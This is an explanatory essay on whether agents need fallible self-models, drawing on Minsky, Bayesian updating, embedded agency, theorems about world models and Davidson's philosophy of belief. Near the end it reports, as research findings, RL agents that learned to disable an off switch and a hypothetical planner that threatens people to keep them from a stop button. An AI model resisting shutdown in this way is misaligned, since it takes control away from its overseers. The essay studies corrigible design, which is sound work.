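# Recursive world models: must an agent model itself as holding a possibly wrong model?

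## World models, self-models and the question

A world model is whatever inside an agent lets it answer questions about what would happen, including what would follow from its own actions. People have world models in this sense, and so do many robots and game-playing programs. A world model is recursive if it also represents the agent as having a world model. A short argument that every adequate world model must be recursive is that the agent is part of the world, its model is part of the agent, and that model may be wrong, so a model that omits these facts omits part of the world. The argument is harder to assess than it looks, partly because "adequate" and "must" can each mean several things, and partly because it doesn't distinguish three claims: that the agent must predict its own actions, that it must represent its own beliefs, and that it must represent those beliefs as fallible, which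 is a much stronger requirement.

### What counts as a world model

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives and choose the best one before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of world models to this suggestion. In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky turned the idea into a test, by which a creature has some knowledge of the world if it can answer a question about an experiment without performing it. He also held that one thing, A\*, is a model of another, A, only for an observer who can consult A\* to learn what they want to know about A. The same object can therefore be a good model for one observer but useless for another who has different questions.

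Current definitions of a world model vary. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a broad definition, under which a world model is a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on the term and defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing resources. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as a bounded-error approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.

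None of these definitions requires a world model to be complete. Zhu says that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. The reference page *World model*, written for agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), says that any useful definition will likely include an error parameter, because an agent typically could not hold a perfect representation of its world. So if a world model must contain a model of the agent, the reason must be something other than the meaning of "world model".

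### Planning with a map, and changing it

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a loading bay to a laboratory. Its world model is a map of the building with travel times. The long route takes 5 minutes. The short route goes through a door that the robot cannot open, and takes 2 minutes if the door is open, or 8 if it is shut and the robot has to turn back. To plan, the robot uses the map to work out the expected time for each route, then takes the quicker one.

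Since the robot does not know whether the door is open, it needs credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. An agent's hypothesis class is the set of possible worlds to which it gives some probability, and its prior is the set of credences it has before new evidence arrives. Suppose the robot's hypothesis class has two members, a world where the door is open (credence 0.6) and a world where it is shut (0.4). The short way then has an expected time of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 minutes, and the robot chooses it.

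On the way, the robot's camera picks up a lamp over the door, red for shut and green for open. The camera is unreliable at that distance. It reports red 90% of the time when the door is shut, but also 20% of the time when the door is open. Before the reading arrives there are four possibilities:

| | Camera reports red | Camera reports green |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
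| Door shut | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

The camera reports red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the standard rule into steps, in which the credence of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence drops to zero and the others are then rescaled by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Here the rule eliminates the green column. The red column adds up to 0.48, and dividing by 0.48 gives 0.25 for open and 0.75 for shut. This is Bayes' law, P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e), where h is a hypothesis and e the evidence. The short way now has an expected time of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.5 minutes, so the robot goes the long way round.

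The robot has planned well and changed its mind for a good reason, though nothing in its calculation was about its own mind. The planner used the robot's credences, which were about the door.

### Minsky's models of models

The usual starting point for representing the model itself is still Minsky's notation. Write W for the world and M for a man in it. When M answers questions about the world, an observer attributes this ability to some mechanism inside M, and that mechanism is W\*, M's model of the world. M is one of the things in the world, so W\* can contain M\*, a model of M. But W\* is one of the things in M, so M\* can contain a model of it, W\*\*. And W\*\* may contain M\*\*, a model of M\*. (The web edition of the paper prints W\*\* in the first of these steps, where the sense requires W\*.)

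M uses W\* to answer ordinary questions about things, such as whether a door is shut, and M\* to answer ordinary questions about himself, such as how tall he is (Minsky's example). He cannot answer broad questions about the nature of the world by consulting W\*. They require general statements about W\*, and for those he needs W\*\*. For very broad questions about his own nature, such as what kind of thing he is, he uses M\*\*, which describes M\*. Minsky proposed this scheme to explain why people believe that they have minds separate from their bodies. On his account, a person's M\* has two loosely connected parts, one for the body and one for goals and social life, and M\*\* yields the belief in a separate mind when someone asks about the division.

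Minsky, who also held that a machine could contain a full description of itself, admitted that he could not say how W\* and W\*\* fit together. W\*\* contains W\* in the sense that it must be able to run W\* as a subroutine, but in a more straightforward sense W\* contains W\*\*. He concluded that "contained in" is too crude to describe relations between parts of programs, and that his intuitive notion of a model was too crude to support a technical theory.

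A further gap, which matters more here, is that the scheme covers how an agent represents its own model but not how it could represent that model as wrong. For Minsky, a model is good when its answers to the questions that matter to the observer agree, on the whole, with the world's answers. To judge whether its own W\* is good, an agent would have to take the observer's place and compare W\* with W, but a description of W\* supplies only one side of that comparison.

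### One robot, four models

The parcel robot's current map omits the robot. The robot's position appears only as the start of a route, and its actions appear as inputs. The map predicts what will happen if the robot takes the short way, but it gives no probability that the robot will take it.

A behavioural self-model, the part of a world model that predicts what the agent itself will do, gives that probability. The forum post *World-models containing self-models* describes how a planner can go wrong without one. The planner learns a model that maps a state and an action to the next state, then searches through possible sequences of actions. One action earns a moderately large reward but forces the planner to do nothing for the rest of the episode. The learned model predicts where this action leads and what happens when the planner does nothing, but it treats every action as a free input,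 so it doesn't represent that the first forces the second. As a result, the search considers plans that include later actions the planner will be unable to take. For the parcel robot, the trap could be a charging dock whose controller holds the robot until the end of the shift. The post proposes adding a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone, and so learns the agent's own behaviour as one more regularity. A commenter objected that this bypasses the agent, because such a model cannot reason from the agent's program to what the agent will do. The objection accurately describes a purely behavioural self-model, which can make correct predictions without representing anything the robot believes.

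A belief self-model represents the agent as having a world model with some content. Suppose the robot's model already has an entry for the door and gains another for how the map marks the door. The robot can now answer questions about why it went the long way round or what a dispatcher who relied on the map would expect. But if the model allows only the combinations "door shut, map marks it shut" and "door open, map marks it open", the robot can represent its own belief but has no way to represent that belief as false.

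A fallible self-model also includes the combinations in which the map is wrong about the door, along with some account of how the map's marking may change. After the red reading, the robot would assign a probability of 0.25 to the door being open while its map marks it shut. Before the reading, it could have worked out that red would raise its credence in "shut" from 0.4 to 0.75 and that green would lower it to about 0.08.

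Working robots come close to this. In active simultaneous localization and mapping, a robot builds a map of an unknown place, estimates its own position on the map, and chooses movements that will improve both. *A Survey on Active Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (Placed, Strader and colleagues, 2022) describes how the robot keeps a probability distribution over its possible states and evaluates a movement by predicting the distribution it would have after moving and taking a new measurement. Such a planner seems to represent something about its beliefs, because in the mathematics beliefs are the states it moves between, though a strict reader might say that it only computes with them.

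Robotics also uses "self-model" in a different sense. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) defines self-modelling as a robot building and maintaining a representation of its own dynamics, meaning how its body moves. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), researchers bent a component of a robot arm, then retrained the arm's learned model of its own shape on data collected after the damage, and the model's predictions became accurate again. This improvement does not show that the model ever represented itself as open to improvement. A record of the agent's own limits comes closer to that, and Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, count such a record as part of the world model of an agent built on a large language model.

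### Being wrong inside the class and outside it

After the red reading, the robot gives 0.75 to "shut". If the door is open, the robot has made an in-class error, meaning that it favours the wrong member of its hypothesis class. The right member still has a credence of 0.25, and further readings can raise it. An out-of-class error, or misspecification, is worse because no hypothesis in the class is true. Realizability excludes this error. It holds when the true world is in the hypothesis class and has a probability above zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that game theorists call the same property a grain of truth.

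Suppose the door is open every morning and shut every afternoon, while both of the robot's hypotheses describe a door that never changes. In 100 readings spread evenly over the day, the camera will report red about 55 times and green about 45 times. Each red multiplies the odds on "shut" by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Each green multiplies the odds on "open" by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The greens outweigh the reds, so the robot ends with odds of more than 70,000 to 1 that the door is open, even though it is shut half the time. More readings of the same kind would only make the robot more confident. Demski and Garrabrant write that when realizability fails, an agent's probabilities can be badly calibrated, and its credences can swing back and forth forever.

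A fallible self-model can therefore represent only some of the ways the agent's world model could be wrong. The robot may be able to represent that the door could be open although its map marks it shut, but unable to represent that the door could be of a kind it has never considered.

### What "must" could mean

The claim that an agent must have a fallible self-model can be read in four ways. The first is that nothing has beliefs unless it has the idea that a belief can be false, so the parcel robot's map does not amount to belief, however accurate it is. The second is that a complete description of the building would include the robot's memory and the mistakes in it, so a map without them is incomplete even if the omission never slows the robot down. The third is that in some worlds no agent can choose the best action without a fallible self-model. The fourth and weakest is that such a model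 is often useful.

For plain world models, there are theorems about results. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. They offer it either-or goals, for instance that a certain transition should occur at most k times in a run of attempts, or more than k times. The agent's choice shows which alternative is likelier, and varying k narrows down the transition's probability P. The error of the resulting estimate is at most

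√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a fifty-fifty transition with δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the bound is about 0.11. The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because their choices place no useful bound on the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and to environments they observe only partially.

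These theorems recover a model of the environment that takes the agent's action as an input. They support the claim that an agent needs a world model, but leave open whether that model must include the agent itself. In at least one sense, having a model is also a weak requirement that even a thermostat can meet. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever a system keeps things within some desired range, as a thermostat does with temperature, an observer can interpret the system's internal states as beliefs that it updates. But the model may be trivial, and the observer supplies part of the interpretation, much as in Minsky's definition.

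### Agents outside and inside their worlds

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the source of the difficulty with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may explore to find out which game it is, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game and a model of it can be complete without him. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is the same kind of agent as Alexei.

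Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the environment she is trying to affect. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Her size alone rules out Alexei's method, because she cannot store one exact model of her world, let alone all the possible ones. Realizability, which Alexei can take for granted, is therefore doubtful for her.

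In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast between "decoupled" and embedded agents, and call the agent and its environment together the "universe". Their embedded agents have hypotheses about universes and predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they start out uncertain about themselves. Being uncertain about what one will do still falls short of representing one's beliefs as possibly false.

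The parcel robot is in Emmy's position. Suppose a porter reads its map each morning and opens every door marked shut. Whether a door is open then depends on how the robot marked it. If the robot's model covers only doors and corridors, it will mark a door shut, find it open, and have nothing in its model that could explain why.

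## The argument from completeness, premise by premise

If a porter opens every door that the robot's map marks shut, the robot's beliefs help to cause what the robot later finds. Few buildings have such a porter, but every agent's beliefs affect at least one thing in its world, namely the agent's own later actions. The argument from completeness starts from this fact. It has four premises:

1. A complete world model represents whatever affects the results of the agent's actions.
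2. The agent's later actions affect those results.
3. The agent's later actions depend on what its model contains at that time.
4. That model may be wrong, and it will change.

The conclusion is that a complete world model includes a fallible self-model, one that represents the agent's own model as something that may be wrong and will change. The last three premises are hard to deny for any agent that learns and acts more than once. Most of the dispute is about what "complete" requires and whether a model that covers all the causes of an agent's behaviour has to describe some of them as beliefs.

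### What "complete" requires

Read literally, the first premise requires too much detail. Every detail of the robot's circuits can affect what it does, and a model with all those details would be as big as the robot. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sums up the difficulty as "An agent can't fit inside its own head." If completeness meant full detail, the conclusion would apply only to models that no agent has.

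A more reasonable standard is that the model rules nothing out in advance. The robot may know very little about its own memory, but if a technician gives it a report of a memory fault, its model can take the report into account. For planning, an even weaker standard is enough. The model must represent anything that would change which action is best, and it can leave out the rest. The examples below use this standard because it makes the premises testable.

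The forum post *Convergence Towards World-Models* offers a reason why agents would move towards complete models. A system under selection, such as a neural network in training or an evolving species, gets feedback that depends on some features of its environment, but it starts with no information about which ones. The further those features are from anything it controls directly, the more of the environment it has to take into account to influence them. So it does best to learn every regularity it can and then search for the ones that matter.

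The post treats the system as outside the environment and calls the alternative a "needless complication" for its purposes. But the complication returns when the post describes the system's rules of thumb as functions that map predicted states of the world to recommended actions. Future states depend on the system's future actions, which these functions are supposed to produce. One suggested workaround is to use a placeholder future in which the system takes some default action, but that is already a crude prediction of the system's own behaviour.

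### The lever

The planner in *World-models containing self-models* fails because it cannot represent that one action will take away its later choices. For example, suppose an episode has ten steps and a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it works. At the first step only, it can instead pull a lever that gives a reward of 3 but disables the robot for the remaining nine steps.

If a planner assumes it will stay free to choose, it values the lever at 3 + 9 = 12, compared with 10 for working throughout. It pulls the lever and gets 3. Repeating the episode doesn't help, because everything its model predicts is correct. If a planner instead predicts its own behaviour, it values the lever at 3, declines to pull it and gets 10.

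Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give a general version of this difference. A policy is a rule that determines an agent's next action based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. In their model, an action can also replace the agent's policy from the next step on. An agent makes an "ignorant" prediction if it computes the future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions, and a "realistic" one if it uses whichever policy will be in force at each step. The planner that pulls the lever makes an ignorant prediction. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifications and judges them by its current goals.

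This supports the premise about later actions, but it doesn't yet show that an agent needs a behavioural self-model. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested a similar trap on agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. An agent crossing a small grid towards a goal could drink whisky on the way for a small reward, but random moves then often replaced the ones it chose. Agents trained by Q-learning drank the whisky. Q-learning scores an action by its reward plus the value of the best next action, as if the agent were certain to take it. Agents trained by a variant of Sarsa, which scores actions by what the agent actually does next, learned to avoid the whisky, as did agents trained by evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by their total reward.

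Neither of the successful methods builds a model that predicts the agent's behaviour. After 100 million training steps, the stored values or the policy had come to reflect the harm from drinking. An agent that can fall into a trap many times may therefore learn to avoid it without a self-model. The lever example counts against a planner that has to work out the consequences in advance.

The example also depends on where the designer draws the line between agent and environment. If the designer added a "robot disabled" state, in which actions have no effect, an ordinary model of states and actions would handle the lever correctly. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the designer recorded the move the agent intended and treated the random replacement as part of how the world responds. But this approach fails if the interference depends on more than what the agent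 would choose in its current situation. For example, if a supervisor inspects the agent's whole policy before deciding whether to step in, the outcome still depends on that policy wherever the line is drawn.

### The bridge

The model of Everitt and colleagues lets an agent change its policy or its goals, but not its beliefs. The last two premises require a case in which the agent's belief goes wrong.

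Suppose the robot knows that a bridge on its route is closed. Every night a maintenance program restores the robot's map from one of two backups, picked at random, and one of the backups predates the closure. So with probability 0.5, tomorrow the robot will wrongly believe that the bridge is open. If it does, it will cross and lose 100. Tonight it can lock the gate to the bridge, but it will lose 5 by doing so.

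A robot that assumes it will still know tomorrow what it knows today expects no loss, so it sees no reason to give up 5 to lock the gate. A robot that foresees its own error compares that 5 with an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 = 50 and locks the gate. Locking is worthwhile if the probability of the false belief is above 0.05. A better model of the bridge would not help the first robot, because its model of the bridge is already correct.

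The example depends on the model becoming wrong, not merely changing. If the map only ever improved overnight, the robot would have a reason to put off some decisions until morning, but none to lock the gate. The example is also narrower than the conclusion it is meant to support. The robot regards tomorrow's model as unreliable while remaining sure of today's, so the example doesn't settle the harder question of whether it could coherently think that its present model is mistaken.

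### Whether a forecast of behaviour is enough

The most serious objection to the argument is that even if all of this is true, a behavioural self-model is enough. The robot's model could contain "with probability 0.5 the robot will cross the bridge" instead of "with probability 0.5 the robot will believe that the bridge is open". The expected loss would still be 50, and the robot would still lock the gate, because the reason it might cross doesn't affect the calculation. The premise that actions depend on beliefs can therefore be true without the agent needing to represent it.

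Under Everitt and colleagues' definition of a policy, a learning algorithm counts as one fixed policy. Its response to a given situation changes with experience, but that experience is part of the history that the policy takes as input. A complete table of such a policy would include every mistake the agent will ever make and every correction, without any reference to beliefs.

The reply is that the robot can do other things besides lock the gate. Suppose that, at a loss of 1, it can leave a note on its own console saying that the bridge is closed and the backup is out of date, to read in the morning. It has never left itself a note before, so its record of its own behaviour shows that it crosses on mornings after the old backup, but not what it would do on such a morning if it read a note. If the robot represents why it crosses, namely that its map marks the bridge as open, it can work out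 that this note would correct the mistake and that a note about the bridge's length would not. Suppose it concludes that the note would cut the probability of crossing from 0.5 to 0.02. The note then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3, which is better than the lock.

The note supports a complaint by a commenter on *World-models containing self-models* that a learned model of behaviour bypasses the agent. The post's author answered that the proposal was to learn a model of the world that contains an approximate or precise model of the agent. Both agreed that such a model would be difficult to evaluate. But the author's answer was a partial concession, because a model of the agent precise enough to predict the effect of a new note must include more than a record of past behaviour.

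A defender of the objection can rightly point out that the complete table has an entry for every history, including those with notes in them. But the robot doesn't have that table, and it can't fill in the missing entries from experience it hasn't had. It needs a rule that sorts possible notes by what they would lead it to take as true, and such a rule is a belief self-model, whatever its designer calls it. So the reply succeeds for a limited agent considering new ways to influence its later self. It doesn't show that belief is indispensable to an agent that somehow already has the whole table, or to one whose options are all familiar.

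The argument also has a logical gap. A model can represent a mistaken belief without representing it as mistaken, or even as a belief. For example, a simulation of the robot's circuits could include the memory cells that hold the old map, and predict from their state that the robot will cross and lose 100, without connecting those cells to the bridge. On a lenient reading, this simulation is a fallible self-model because it includes the combination of a closed bridge and a memory state that leads the robot to cross. On a stricter reading, the model must also treat the memory as being about the bridge, so the conclusion does not follow from the premises. But the robot needs the stricter kind of model to write a useful note, because it has to know what its memory gets wrong.

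### What theorems about capable agents prove

Foreseeing its error saves the robot 45, which gives some reason to hope for a theorem that every sufficiently capable agent has a self-model. The closest existing results are about models of the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces them to the good-regulator theorem of 1970, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In 2024, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

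In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved that an environment's transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent's choices between either-or goals. The theorem is limited to environments with finitely many states, each reachable from every other by some sequence of actions, and transition probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully and follows a deterministic policy. Within those limits, the method seems robust. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals with more steps (n).

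These assumptions exclude both of the examples above. An agent that sees the full state at every step cannot be wrong about whether a bridge is closed. If every state can be reached from every other, no lever can permanently disable the agent. The recovered quantity, P(s′ | s, a), does not depend on the agent's later choices. The proof uses the agent's policy to estimate how the environment behaves, and never requires the agent to model that policy. Richens and colleagues also say their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it, and that the proof supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

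Even for the environment, the theorem's error bound does not rule out ignorance of rare events. With n = 51 and a permitted shortfall δ of 0.1, the recovered estimate for a transition of probability 0.01 can be off by 0.021, about twice the probability itself. An extension of the theorem to the agent's own memory would presumably have the same weakness, which matters because rare mistakes are often the ones an agent most needs to foresee.

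To extend the theorem to agents that randomize, Cifuentes had to require δ below 1/2, because an agent that may do half as well as the best can toss a coin between the two sides of every either-or goal and reveal nothing. With that restriction, the theorem holds even in a world where all states look alike to the agent. Such an agent has no idea where it is, but it can still do well because the test goals are about the true states, and an optimal policy for them picks the likelier side at the first step and then moves at random. Cifuentes points out that the agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. It can therefore count as having a world model without ever knowing where it is, so success on these goals is little evidence of whether it keeps track of its own beliefs.

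*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to what the completeness argument needs. Nayebi assumes only that the agent does well on average, and proves a result about what it must remember. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a certain event has probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent that bets on whether the event will happen, and whose memory does not distinguish the two histories, will win half of its bets when it could have won 90%, a relative shortfall of 44%. An agent with a smaller shortfall must therefore remember the difference.

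Now suppose the event is that the robot's map will mark the bridge as open tomorrow. By the same reasoning, a robot that bets well on this must distinguish the histories that lead to its errors from those that do not. But Nayebi's tests do not include such bets. Each test prescribes a sequence of actions, which the environment then carries out, so the agent's later choices play no part. Nayebi writes that "Necessity is task-relative", and that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Putting the agent itself into the tests could yield a theorem about self-models, but it would show only that agents need to predict themselves if their success depends on it, which is much less than the completeness argument claims.

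Having the agent regulate its own internal state does not help either. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues, which lets an observer interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs, covers such systems, but even then the beliefs are about the environment.

A self-description is provably necessary in one special case. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a finite system that can make any change to itself, computes those changes itself, and receives no copy of its code from outside. Such a system must hold a complete description of its own source code, because it must be able to write that code out in full. The requirement comes from self-rewriting, which the parcel robot never does. The description is also only of the code's text, and a program can print its own source perfectly without being able to represent that anything in it is false.

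### Bennett's orders of self

Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, does claim to prove that agents need selves. The paper is about what could count as evidence of consciousness in a machine, but its theorems concern behaviour. They involve three orders of self:

- A first-order self is an internal statement that holds in every episode the agent caused and in none that it merely observed. If several statements qualify, Bennett takes the "weakest", which is the one compatible with the most further descriptions.
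- A second-order self is the agent's representation of how an audience represents the agent.
- A third-order self is a deeper nesting of the same kind, in which the agent represents the audience as representing the agent's picture of the audience's picture of it.

According to the theorem about self-caused episodes, if an agent could do better by responding differently to what it did and what it saw, its internal state must distinguish the two. This is close to a truism, since no agent can act on a difference it does not register. Strictly, the agent needs to record the difference only to get that improvement.

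Bennett uses a signalling game to argue for the second-order self. A speaker has to send one bit to a listener who is equally likely to read every signal literally or to flip every signal. The speaker may first send a test signal and see how the listener reads it. A speaker that ignores the response succeeds at most half the time, while one that uses it can always succeed. Bennett says that using the response requires a second-order self. But the speaker only needs to send a 0 as the test and flip the real message if the listener reads the 0 as a 1, which takes one bit of memory about the listener. Whether that counts as representing how the listener represents the speaker depends on how broadly one reads the definition.

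The theorem about the third-order self concerns trust. Before the other player decides whether to trust it, one player can give up an amount c of its payoff to remove its own option of exploiting the other. If such binding is impossible, the only equilibrium without empty threats or promises has no trust. If binding is possible and c is below 1, there is an equilibrium with binding and trust. The theorem shows the value of being able to restrict one's later choices, as the robot does when it locks the gate. It doesn't show that the player needs a nested picture of its partner, because a machine with a fixed rule of always binding itself would make the same move.

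Bennett's simulations support the practical claims in the same limited way. The signalling experiment used randomly generated codes, and the listener's code differed from the one the speaker had learned. Speakers succeeded 18.5% of the time without test signals, 92.6% with two well-chosen ones, and 96.1% when they knew the listener's code. In the trust experiment's basic model, promises alone produced no trust, while binding produced trust in 44% of cases over one round and 95% over five. Once the simulation included some players who keep their word, promises alone also produced trust, in 63% of cases over one round. The third experiment found that choosing a rule from limited evidence by weakness generalized better than choosing by simplicity. None of the three compared agents with self-models to agents without them.

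Bennett's discussion of the self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues is more useful for the completeness argument. Bennett argues that an agent can predict itself and still fail to tell its own effects from other events, to make itself understood, or to commit itself. This agrees with the example of the note, where a forecast of behaviour was not enough. But none of Bennett's orders of self requires the agent to represent its own beliefs as possibly false. The second-order self comes closest, but it lets the agent represent the listener's mistake rather than its own.

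### Leaving self-knowledge out on purpose

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, designs hypothetical agents with general intelligence that are meant to be safe to switch off. Their planning models are deliberately incomplete. Each agent records states, its actions and what followed, and uses this record to learn a function L that predicts how the environment responds. Holtman points out that the record also contains samples of the agent's own policy, so a second learning system could produce a model M of how the agent behaves, which would be a behavioural self-model. None of Holtman's designs uses M to plan.

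One of the designs has three safety interlocks. The agent stops acting for good if someone presses a stop button, if a time limit passes, or if its expected success at its goals rises above a ceiling. To choose an action, the agent builds a "planning world" from L, finds the best policy there, and performs that policy's first action in the real world. The planning world leaves out the interlocks, so the agent keeps acting there even if someone presses the button. The planner therefore expects no direct loss from being stopped and has no direct reason to keep people away from the button. This is the same mistake the other planner makes when it expects 12 from the lever, but here the designer intends it.

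The agents that Langlois and Everitt trained show the same trade-off. With some training methods, the agents failed to avoid the whisky and left an off switch alone. With the others, they avoided the whisky and learned to disable the switch. An agent that accounts for interference with its later actions does so whether the interference comes from drink or a supervisor.

Holtman's design doesn't remove every reason to interfere with the button. A planner might find, for example, that threatening people works better if they cannot reach the button first. The agent may also damage an interlock by accident, because of an error in the learned function L or a random exploratory action. But Holtman rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would remove the interlocks to earn more reward, because it confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world maximizes the reward,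 while the real agent just performs the action that the planning calculation returns. On this account, even a real agent that had learned M would behave the same way, as long as M was not used to build the planning world.

So a capable agent need not plan with a complete model, and its designers may have good reasons to prevent it from doing so. A defender of the completeness argument can still object that an incomplete model omits something true, and sometimes the omission has serious consequences. A robot built to Holtman's design would not lock the gate to the bridge, because in its planning world it always acts on the true state of the bridge.

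## Whether having beliefs already requires the idea of being wrong

The argument from completeness assumes that the agent has beliefs and concerns whether its world model must include them. On a bolder view, nothing has beliefs unless it has the idea that a belief can be false. If that is right, every believer already has the main ingredient of a fallible self-model, and a creature without that idea may behave competently but doesn't think anything. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued for this view in "Rational Animals" (1982), reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001).

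### Davidson's argument

Davidson wanted to show that only creatures with language can think. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. To have any thought, such as a hope, a fear or an intention, a creature must have beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, it must grasp the contrast between what someone believes and what is so.
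4. To grasp that contrast, it must have language.

The first three premises are enough to show that every thinker has the idea of being wrong. They could be true even if the premise about language is false.

Davidson supports the first premise with an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree, but the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog barks at the oak, and Malcolm says it thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and a person could believe the cat went up the oak without believing it went up the oldest tree. It is hard to see what would settle which of these the dog believes. Davidson adds that a creature needs many other beliefs to think of something as a tree at all, for instance that trees grow and need water. Beliefs therefore come in large connected sets, and fearing or hoping that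 the cat went up the oak draws on the same set.

Davidson argues that successfully predicting what dogs will do by crediting them with beliefs is not enough to show that they have beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might predict a missile's path by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson says that this observer might be justified, but would still be wrong. He therefore looks for what else belief requires.

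### The coin in the pocket

Suppose a man believes that there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds no coin. He stops believing that the coin is there, and he may also come to believe that his earlier belief was false. For Davidson, only a person who forms this second belief is surprised, and anyone else is at most startled. Surprise in this sense includes a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief. Davidson then claims that having any belief requires a stock of beliefs, and that no creature can have that stock without being open to this kind of surprise. The second premise follows.

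On this view, a believer needs the concept of belief but doesn't have to reflect on every thought. The man can believe all day that he has a coin without once reflecting that he believes it.

The argument's weak point is its claim that every believer can be surprised. "Surprise" can mean just a mismatch between what a system predicted and what it then detected. A heating controller might predict that a room will reach 20 degrees in an hour, measure 17, and lower its estimate of how fast the room warms. Information theory measures this kind of surprise as −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the system assigned to the event. An event assigned a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one assigned 1/64 scores 6. The controller can compute this score and correct its estimate without representing the estimate as something it believed, or as false, so in Minsky's notation it revises W\* without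 having any W\*\*.

"Surprise" can also mean the thought "I was wrong", as it does for Davidson. His argument works only if the word keeps this meaning throughout, because a mere mismatch doesn't require the concept of belief. But the claim that every believer can be surprised is much more plausible if surprise is only a mismatch. Believers must be able to change their minds, because a state that no evidence could change would hardly be a belief. Davidson gives no comparable reason why they must also be able to notice the change.

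A story by Donald Weiss, which Davidson discusses, shows how hard it is to tell from behaviour whether a creature only has beliefs or also reflects on them. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth, alone and without language. He heats an unfamiliar metal and hammers it, but it stays hard. He tries again, more slowly, and fails. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss takes this as strong evidence that Arthur reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that Arthur has reflective thoughts if he is surprised, but objects that Weiss's description of his movements begs the question. A third possibility is that Arthur had beliefs, but that all of them were about metal and fire. He expected the metal to soften, and when it didn't, he looked for something that would work. Davidson's argument has to rule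 this out, and the story gives no grounds for doing so.

Davidson has a reason for setting the standard so high. An observer can call the controller's estimate wrong or credit the missile with a false belief. But for an error to be an error from the creature's own point of view, the creature seems to need the idea that how things are doesn't depend on how it takes them to be. Davidson suggests that this idea comes from communication. By analogy, a person bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but often not its distance, because judging distance requires sightings from two places. Two creatures who respond to the same object and talk to each other provide two such viewpoints.

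Davidson puts the word "argument" in quotation marks and admits he doesn't know how to show that this is the only source of the idea of objective truth. Even if it were, the analogy would explain how creatures get that idea, but not why a creature without that idea has no beliefs.

### Three concepts of belief

Adina Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that "the concept of belief" can mean at least three things, and that Davidson's argument fails on each.

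| Concept of belief | What it takes to have it | Do all believers have it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Understanding that others may represent the world falsely, and what leads them to do so | No, if young children lack it | No, if infants have it |
| Intermediate | Attributing mental states to oneself and others | Davidson gives no good reason to think so | Not in its weaker form; unclear in its stronger form |
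| Deflationary | Grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be | Possibly | No |

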